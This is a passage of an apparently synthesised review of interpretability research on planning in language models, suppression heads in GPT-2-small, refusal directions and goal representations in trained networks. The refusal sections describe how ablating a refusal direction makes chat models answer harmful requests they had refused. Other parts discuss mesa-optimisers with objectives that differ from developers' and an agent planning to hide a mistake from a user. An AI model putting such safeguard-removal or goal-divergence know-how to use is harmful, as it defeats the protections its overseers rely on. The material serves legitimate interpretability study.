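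Setting these features to zero harmed performance only on the "an" examples. In examples that a model had got wrong, the researchers also multiplied the activations of its planning features by five. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct, but again had almost no effect where "a" was correct. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have a similar mechanism but do not always activate it strongly enough. When these models failed on "an" examples, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

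The same result could also occur if the output of the "accountant" features happened to point partly towards "an", because amplifying them would then raise the score of "an" without any intermediate step. To test this, the researchers repeated both interventions with all the other features frozen at their normal activations, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, as expected if the model uses the noun to work out the article.

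Hanna and Ameisen answer the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word by reporting that the models also plan for "is" before "1 dog left", which is much harder to regard as one word. Their Spanish version of the task, in which the model chooses between "el" and "la", was less successful. The planning features in that version responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

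### Couplets with little backward planning

The same researchers then gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, written by a larger Qwen-3 model on 43 topics. The 14-billion model completed about 60 per cent of them with a full rhyme, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. But judging by its circuits, it started most second lines with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line. It then copied the features for the rhyming sound and used them to choose the last word.

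To test for plans directly, researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line. They multiplied the original features by −3, then added the features from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. That rate is respectable given that these models rhyme only 60 per cent of the time without intervention.

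To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from a line the model had written while steered towards the new rhyme, and from the line it had written originally. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often there than in the original line. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both. The steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but apparently not in a way that prepared for the ending.

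The researchers found hints of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the promoted word. Qwen-3-14B may therefore be able to plan a phrase in advance, even if it seldom does so for a whole line.

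### A rhyme that moves to the line break

Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but that only Gemma-3-27B used this information there. They also ran both tests on smaller models in each family.

Subtracting a probe's accuracy at the next token from its accuracy at the line break measures how special the line break is. This difference grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in the models with up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest ones.

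Activation patching gave different results. The researchers used five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line: doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. They replaced every layer's activations at one position and generated 20 completions per pair. The table shows how often the model switched to the inserted rhyme.

| Model | Last word replaced (%) | Line break replaced (%) |
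|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Probes found more information at the line break in larger Gemma-3 models, but the models only began to use that information somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters.

Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and patching them one at a time showed where it begins to rely on the line break. In the early layers, replacing the activation at the last word switched the rhyme, but replacing the one at the line break did not. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word dropped sharply while the effect at the line break rose, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33. By then, the model had evidently copied the rhyme to the line break and was reading it from there.

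The researchers next looked for the attention heads that do the copying. Replacing the output of any single head in layers 27 to 45 at the line break had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word and replaced the top few together. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five switched the rhyme in 46 per cent of completions. Two of the five are in layer 30 and three are in layer 28. Perhaps the unaltered heads carry enough of the original rhyme to outweigh one or two altered ones.

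Path patching isolates the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. Patching the five heads this way switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions. Replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer switched it in 63 per cent, so the five heads achieved about 90 per cent of that effect. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs. The 90 per cent figure is the best result from several set sizes. With six to nine heads, the switch rate was sometimes as low as 44 per cent, about 70 per cent of the rate for the whole residual stream, and with 15 heads it fell to 32 per cent.

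The identification of the five heads depends on only five prompt pairs, and the switch rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 per cent for one pair to 90 per cent for another. The evidence for the move to the line break is stronger, because the researchers also found it by steering with average differences between ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no appreciable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

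The patching experiment also provides little evidence about backward planning. Each prompt included the first three words of the second line, and the researchers scored only the rhyme. For example, after "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the prompt supplied "and hoped that", and the patched model finished with "someone would appear". It is unknown whether the model chose "someone would" in order to reach "appear".

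### Do all language models plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, draw a much broader conclusion, that implicit planning is universal in language models and starts at about 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines. They then subtracted one average from another and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This redirected the rhyme in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

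Maar and colleagues agree on the facts with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma-2-9B. They disagree about what steering at the last word of the first line shows. Maar and colleagues count it as evidence of forward planning, because a change early in the text alters a word written much later. But changing the representation of that last word from "sick" to "pain" is close to changing the prompt. A model that did not plan, and looked back for a word to rhyme with only at the end of the second line, would respond in the same way. Steering at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break is not itself a rhyming word.

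Even at the line break, information can influence the rhyme without being necessary for it. Gemma-3-27B could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break alone or to the last word alone, but not when they blocked both. This fits the "either suffices" arrangement from the ablation experiments, so removing the rhyme from the line break alone would probably not stop the model from rhyming.

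Their evidence for backward planning comes from a regeneration test. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, there is no rhyme to complete, so a word like "trick" should be common only if the rest of the line leads towards it. In every model, the original rhyme sound came up more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led towards theirs.

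This contradicts the Qwen-3 couplet result. Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement can't be because one group chose models that plan. Differences between the tests probably explain much of it. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model completed the lines, and strong steering towards the rhyme could hide a modest difference in how well the lines prepared for it. They also changed only the rhyme features their search had found, which missed some, whereas an average difference captures everything that varies with the rhyme.

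The regeneration test may also err in the other direction, by suggesting a plan where there was none. A model could write without a plan until a rhyming word happened to fit, then end the line there, and that line would also lead towards its last word. The topic may also contribute, because a first line that ends in "night" invites a second line about darkness, for which "light" is a natural ending. Topic is less likely to explain the lines written under steering, because the first lines they followed ended in a different sound.

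Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering. They steered at the question mark from one noun to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", and the proportion of "a" and "an" in the answers shifted in all 23 models. This can be reconciled with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models to produce "an" at all, because a shift in proportion is a weaker requirement than choosing the right article, and the prompts included one example of each. The steering vectors came from questions whose answers began with different articles, so they may also have carried information about the article. The experiment with frozen features on Qwen-3 addresses a similar concern, but steering with average differences does not.

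*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies the strictest test of the five studies. Subtracting the features for a later word must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the later word, and remove the later word from the output.

Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features passed the test. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final word. But the circuit also included features for sounds such as "et", and a model that had selected a sound but not a word would fail a test for the word. Maar and colleagues steered towards sounds and would have counted that as a plan. The two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model planned the same couplet, without disagreeing about what it did.

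The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 Python problems that it solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers 1. After writing "sorted(marks", it added a comma because it was going to specify the sorting key. Suppressing features for the later "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The researchers left the other 36 problems unclassified, partly because suppression sometimes produced nonsense. Such output may mean only that the intervention had damaged the model.

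Before Google trained the model to follow instructions, it solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It sometimes planned for the wrong output. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, features for "2" and for a minus sign were both active, and the model wrote an incorrect formula with the minus sign. When the minus-sign features were suppressed, it wrote the correct formula. Instruction training seems to have improved how the model chose between plans it could already form.

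| Study | Models | What counts as evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing a planned word at the line break changes the ending and the words before it | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | The planned word or rhyme changes the output and the context suits it | Plans for articles, rarely for whole lines |
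| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Replacing the state at the line break changes the rhyme | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32 billion | Steering at the last word or line break changes the rhyme, and lines lead towards it | Planning in every model |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a planned word changes the next token and later ones | No plan in the carrot couplet, plans in 13 programming tasks |

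The widest disagreement, over whether every model plans or only one does, comes from different definitions of planning. But Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B gave different results even under identical patching, and size cannot be the whole reason because Llama-3.1-70B is larger than both. Results also depend on the task. Qwen-3-14B plans for the word "accountant" but seldom for a line of verse, and Gemma-2-2B plans in some programs but not in the carrot couplet.

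Even within one model, different plans may use different components. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the first line into the second. In four couplets, replacing only these heads' output with their output under steering recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering. The same heads contributed little to question answering, where a head in a later layer seemed more important. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the models have a general planning mechanism. They suggest that training produces separate abilities, starting with those that most improve the prediction of common text.

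### Plans that span many steps

To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to plan one token ahead, and to write a rhyme, about eight. An AI agent that repairs a program may need to read several files, run a test, edit the code and run the test again, making dozens of tool calls. None of these experiments shows whether a model represents such a sequence in advance.

A researcher studying a rhyme knows which word to look for, but a plan to repair a program, or to hide a mistake from a user, could succeed with many different words. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to an action, such as refusing a request, and tracing its causes instead of those of a single token. They did not try this on long tasks, because the Qwen-3 models they studied struggle with complex planning.

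An agent could also produce a long, orderly series of actions without a latent plan. It could write its plan down and reread it after each tool call, or work out a sensible next step from the conversation each time, with no stored plan. To distinguish these from a latent plan, researchers could change a suspected latent plan early in the task while keeping all the visible text the same. They would then have to show that the change altered both the outcome and the tool calls leading up to it. A failure to follow the inserted plan would be hard to interpret, because each tool call returns new information and a good plan should sometimes change in response.

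The way developers train agents gives some reason to expect more planning than the couplets show. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then sees the correct one. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", it still sees "an" before predicting the next word, so the mistake affects only one prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a poor early choice can make the rest of the output worse. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan, but nobody has tested the idea in these experiments by comparing models before and after long reinforcement learning.

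## Components that hold back a response

The literature uses "inhibition" for at least three ways in which a language model holds back a response. A component can lower the score of a word that the model was about to write, or it can steer other components' attention away from a distracting word so that they never promote it. It can also make the model decline a whole request, which affects the entire answer rather than one word.

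Researchers worked out the two word-level kinds of component in GPT-2-small in 2022 and 2023. The model has only 144 attention heads and was already old by then, but later studies still use the same task and much of the same vocabulary.

### Blocking attention to a repeated name

In the name task, GPT-2-small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this form. It gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of them, and the average difference was 3.56. A model can do the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and writing the other. The researchers used path patching, working backwards from the output, to identify 26 attention heads that together roughly carry out this procedure.

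Three attention heads, called name movers, carry out the last step. At the end of the sentence, they attend to an earlier name and raise that name's score. They could copy "Mary" as easily as "John", so the result depends on where they attend. Four other heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "Mary"), direct that attention. They attend to the second "Mary" and write information to the residual stream at the end of the sentence, where the name movers read it. When the researchers patched only that route, the name movers attended more to the first "Mary" and less to "John".

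The S-inhibition heads send two signals to the name movers. The identity of the repeated name makes them attend less to "Mary" wherever it occurs, and the position of its first occurrence makes them attend less to the second word of the sentence, whatever name is there. Tests with prompts that reversed one signal and preserved the other showed that both mattered, but position mattered more. The position comes from earlier heads that detect the repetition. Patching those heads with output that carried a different position did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position did less than 8 per cent as much.

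If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause mistakes. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John had a good day. Mary gave the apple to". The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "Mary" instead, the share was only 0.4 per cent, so the increase was not due to the longer prompt.

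The circuit is incomplete, however. It kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09 logits. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't include. The researchers also left the MLPs largely unexamined, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

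### Lowering the score of a predicted word

Two of the 26 heads attend to "John", the correct answer, as the name movers do, but lower its score. Removing their direct contribution increases the model's preference for "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative heads help prevent confident mistakes.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about names. It found that the head usually improves predictions by lowering the score of a word that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", because models often predict that words will repeat. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The head does the same thing in the name task, where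 it seemed to be making errors. The name movers predict "John", and the head lowers the score of "John", though not by enough to change the answer.

Some of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how the head would change the output scores if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a particular token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, it was the predicted token.

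To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its response only to words in the text that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part of that response that lowered those words' scores. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated),

where D is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions. If ablating the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the share explained would be 77 per cent. The measured share was 76.9 per cent, rising to 88.1 per cent for the hundredth of cases in which the head mattered most. These figures cover the head's direct effect on the output across general text, which makes them better evidence of its role than a result on one task. They do not show that it is the only component with that role. The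 other negative head also suppresses copying, and often does more of it when the first is missing.

Copy suppression also accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task, because the negative heads have less to oppose once the name movers are gone. Much of the rest comes from eight backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads:

| Type of head | When the name movers promote "John" | Effect of attending to "John" |
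|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "John" more | lowers its score |
| Backup | attends to "John" less | raises its score |

The name movers suppress the backup heads, so the backup heads become more active when the name movers are ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

McDougall and colleagues did not establish why negative heads form. The heads may correct overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 7 turned GPT-2-small from overconfident to underconfident. They may instead counteract crude copying by earlier components. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) offers some support for this second explanation from three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. During training, the models' performance on the name task dipped below chance while components were already promoting the repeated name.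 Suppression developed later, as performance recovered. This order is consistent with copying creating a need for suppression, but also with other explanations.

In each fully trained model, the paper identified the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. All three heads attended from the end of the sentence to the second occurrence of the repeated name, as GPT-2-small's S-inhibition heads do, but their output also lowered that name's score directly. A single head may therefore both block attention to a word and directly lower its score.

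### Suppression in larger models

A model that lists the cities of a country has to hold back each city it has already named. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined this kind of task in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and other models. Attention lowered the scores of earlier answers, while MLPs promoted possible answers and lowered the score of the subject (here the country's name). But most attention heads contributed moderately to both promotion and suppression, and the paper suggests that recall and suppression may not be independent. Removing enough heads to make such a model repeat cities would probably also make it worse at recalling them.

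A model must also hold back its usual answer to a question when adding "not" makes that answer wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested five attention heads in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, selected because they seemed to suppress the original answer. It replaced these heads' outputs on negated prompts with their outputs on the same prompts without negation. On 1,540 prompt pairs not used to select the heads, this moved the gap between the two answers 21.4 per cent of the way back to its value without negation, compared with an average of 2.1 per cent for random sets of five heads from the same layers.

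One head's effect was specific to suppression, as restoring only what it had copied from the answer words made the original answer about 14 per cent more likely and the alternative about 3 per cent less likely. The heads differed less from random heads in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where restoring five heads moved the gap by 29.5 per cent, compared with 12.0 per cent for random heads. In both models, these heads help hold back the original answer, but most of the effect of negation remains unexplained.

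### Declining to answer about an unfamiliar name

Models also decline to answer questions when they don't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name they had invented, it declined to name a sport.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses attribution graphs to identify a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates features for known names and answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and let the model reply. With an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay active. An ordinary answer about Michael Jordan therefore depends on one group of features inhibiting another that would otherwise hold back the answer.

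To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, or suppressed the features that normally lead the model to decline. The model then claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. A missing response appeared, as one would expect from removing an inhibitor, but the model had made it up. So an ablation that makes a model answer a question it had declined doesn't show that the model had been concealing knowledge.

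This mechanism may also explain some errors in unmodified models. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. Apparently his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal to answer, even though the model could not recall his papers.

The "can't answer" features differ from a negative head in GPT-2-small because they also promote a response, such as an apology or a statement that the model doesn't know. They might hold back "basketball" by lowering its score or simply by making a different reply more likely. Refusals of harmful requests are similarly hard to interpret, because researchers can observe the refusal but have to infer what the model would otherwise have written.

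### The claim of a single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream controls whether chat models refuse. Removing it from the activations, a method called directional ablation, made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Ablation usually had little effect on tests of other abilities, except for a test of truthfulness. This is strong evidence by the standards of this field because the direction was necessary for many refusals, sufficient to cause others, and fairly specific.

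The finding is that an experimenter can control refusals by changing one quantity, which is a narrower claim than "refusal is located in one direction". It does not show what information determines that quantity, how many components contribute to it, or whether other directions would work equally well.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models represent the judgement that a request is harmful and the refusal itself along different directions. Steering along a harmfulness direction tended to make models judge harmless requests to be harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement.

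*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. The cosine between its harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But the figure depends on how one constructs the directions. Another pair in the same model, computed from overlapping sets of prompts, had a cosine of 0.98. The causal evidence also varied between models. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of judgements in one Qwen2.5 model, but an apparent effect in Llama-3.1 disappeared in a better-controlled version of the experiment.

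Reblitz-Richardson also used activation patching to test what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Swapping activations between matched requests changed both the model's tendency to refuse and its moral judgement. Restricting the swap to 16 directions that represent moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Swapping along a single harmfulness direction reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend more on a narrow signal of harm than on broad moral content. However, there were only 42 pairs, and in a related comparison the uncertainty interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero. In Llama-3.1, the corresponding figures for moral content were 79 per cent for judgement and 85 per cent for refusal, so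 its refusals appear to depend more on broad moral content than OLMo-3's do.

The refusal direction is more specific to refusal in some models than in others. Ablating it in Llama-3.1 reduced accuracy on 48 moral judgement questions from 75 to 60 per cent, while ablating random directions had almost no effect. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, ablating the refusal direction changed moral judgements no more than ablating random directions did.

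### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal and found whole regions of them. Each region is a cone, the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). A cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so finding one that controls refusal cannot show that it is the only one.

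The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, because more of the directions inside the cone had a weak effect. This happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones, perhaps because a wider residual stream has room for more directions of this kind.

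Two perpendicular directions can be part of the same mechanism. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that point, but later layers respond to the altered activations and may change the second direction. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with two perpendicular refusal directions. They therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged through the layers. They found several directions that nearly met this test and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to have less effect than the last. Ablating several of them affected refusal more than ablating one, as would be expected if they acted on partly separate mechanisms.

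There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which makes it harder to tell distinct mechanisms apart. Second, a search for directions that can control refusal may find some that the model does not ordinarily use. The researchers partly addressed this second concern by showing that specially chosen text in a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, but the experiment does not show how often the model uses that direction on normal prompts.

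### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control knob

Most studies of refusal use harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six involve safety, content policy or professional advice. Two involve requests that assume abilities or human qualities the model lacks, and two involve requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last involves harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

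The researchers computed a direction for each type of refusal. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and policy refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

Adding almost any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction affected how the model worded its refusals more than how often it refused. One direction led the model to stress that it was not human, another to express confusion, and others to give moral objections or professional disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. However, most refusal rates in the main comparison were above 90 per cent, which leaves little room for differences to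 show, and the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen.

Ablation showed differences that steering had not. Removing the direction for safety refusals greatly reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests that assumed abilities they didn't have or that lacked necessary information. An experiment that used only harmful requests would have missed these refusals and made the safety direction look like the basis of all refusals.

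Sparse autoencoders suggested an explanation. A small core of features was active across many types of refusal, along with a longer list of features particular to one or a few types. A simplified example shows how this arrangement could produce both results. Suppose that the activations have three parts: a shared core, a part for safety refusals and a part for missing information. The two refusal directions are

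safety = (1, 1, 0) and missing information = (1, 0, 1).

The two directions have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Adding either one raises the core by 1, so both make the model more likely to refuse. A request that lacks necessary information might have activations of (2, 0, 2). Ablating the safety direction turns these into (1, −1, 2). This halves the core but leaves the part for missing information intact, and that part may be enough to cause a refusal.

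Some of the shared features seem to respond to harm in one set of prompts and to missing abilities in another. The researchers analysed the features at only one point in the model's processing. They covered only two of the three models because suitable autoencoders were not available for the third. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether larger ones have the same shared core.

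### A direction that many components write

One direction can also control refusal when no single head or MLP does, because many of them may write to it. Suppose that 50 heads each contribute 0.2 along a refusal direction, for a total of 10, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 6. Removing any one head leaves 9.8, so the model still refuses, but removing the direction brings the total to 0 and stops the refusal. A researcher who only ablates heads one at a time will correctly find that no single head controls refusal, but will miss the direction that does.

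In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating one direction could eliminate refusals on the requests tested, but dozens of heads write to that direction. After a correction for effects not specific to refusal, the leading head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the attention heads' contribution, the top ten for 45 per cent, and the top 67 for 80 per cent. MLPs supplied 38 per cent of everything written towards the decision. Control of refusal is therefore concentrated in one direction but spread across heads and layers.

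Even for a direction, the result can depend on how the researcher ablates it. In a more limited ablation of the same direction in OLMo-3, refusals among 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in coherent text. Ablating five random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction was clearly involved in the decision, but removing it this way did not simply remove an inhibition against answering.

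None of the directions tested in GPT-OSS-20B gave equivalent control over refusals. The September 2026 study tested three candidates on varied requests that had not been used to find them. One reversed 4 per cent of the refusals while keeping the output coherent, and another reversed none. The third appeared to remove 88 per cent, but only because the model stopped producing coherent text. GPT-OSS-20B reasons at length before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that its refusals are spread across that reasoning.

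## Components that set the goal or task

Removing a refusal direction changes whether a model acts on a request. Some researchers also hope to change a model's goal while leaving its skills intact. That would be easiest if the model contained a general search process and stored its goal separately, because rewriting the goal would then redirect the whole search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers rewarded. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a network is a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching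 for ways to do so. The paper therefore distinguishes the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions.

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to "retarget the search". Researchers would find the system's own concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then find the system's search process and point it at that concept. The proposal depends on the network containing both the concept and the search process, and Wentworth acknowledges that it leaves open which target to choose.

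In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics doubt that the search and the goal would be so separate. No system can consider every plan, so much of its skill would lie in the heuristics that suggest which plans to consider, and these may suit only one goal. One commenter gives the example of retargeting the chess engine Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible. Its heuristics for recognising winning moves would be little help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough guide to any destination. He adds that people can apply themselves to almost any job they are given, though he thinks they spend most of their time acting on habit.

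The rival view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts and that past rewards have strengthened. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, the thoughts that led to it become more likely in similar situations. On this view, a network trained by reinforcement learning might have many shards and no single goal to rewrite. An edit could strengthen or weaken one shard, but the network would be easier to redirect towards some ends than others.

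### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it chooses each move from a picture of the maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for that corner earned much the same reward.

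When the cheese was not in the corner, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. A simple statistical model predicted the choice from three distances with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The network evidently has at least two tendencies, one to go to the cheese and one to go to the corner, and cheese that looks close activates the first.

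The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid corresponding to the maze. The researchers inspected them by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations of these channels with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, although they also carry some other information.

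The researchers could also redirect the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this depth to +5.5. It then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered activation. To measure this control, they calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11. A score of 0.695 on a ten-step path means only a 2.6 per cent chance of completing it without a single deviation. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the top right were also harder to reach, as one would expect if the edit had to compete with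 the tendency to go there.

Steering gave further evidence of separate tendencies. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects at once.

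Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but the channels may only represent where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. When the researchers edited the channels to indicate cheese far from the corner, the network did not go to it, just as it tends not to go to real cheese there. Later layers therefore seem to determine whether the network goes to the location the channels indicate. Altering the channels gives the network a false location for the cheese, whereas changing its goal would make it go to something else while still representing the cheese's location correctly.

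The evidence for several context-dependent tendencies is stronger, which favours shard theory for this network. But training rewarded two goals almost equally, which may be why the network learned both. The Sokoban network is closer to Wentworth's picture, because it extends routes towards squares that its target channels mark. However, those channels also represent something on the board.

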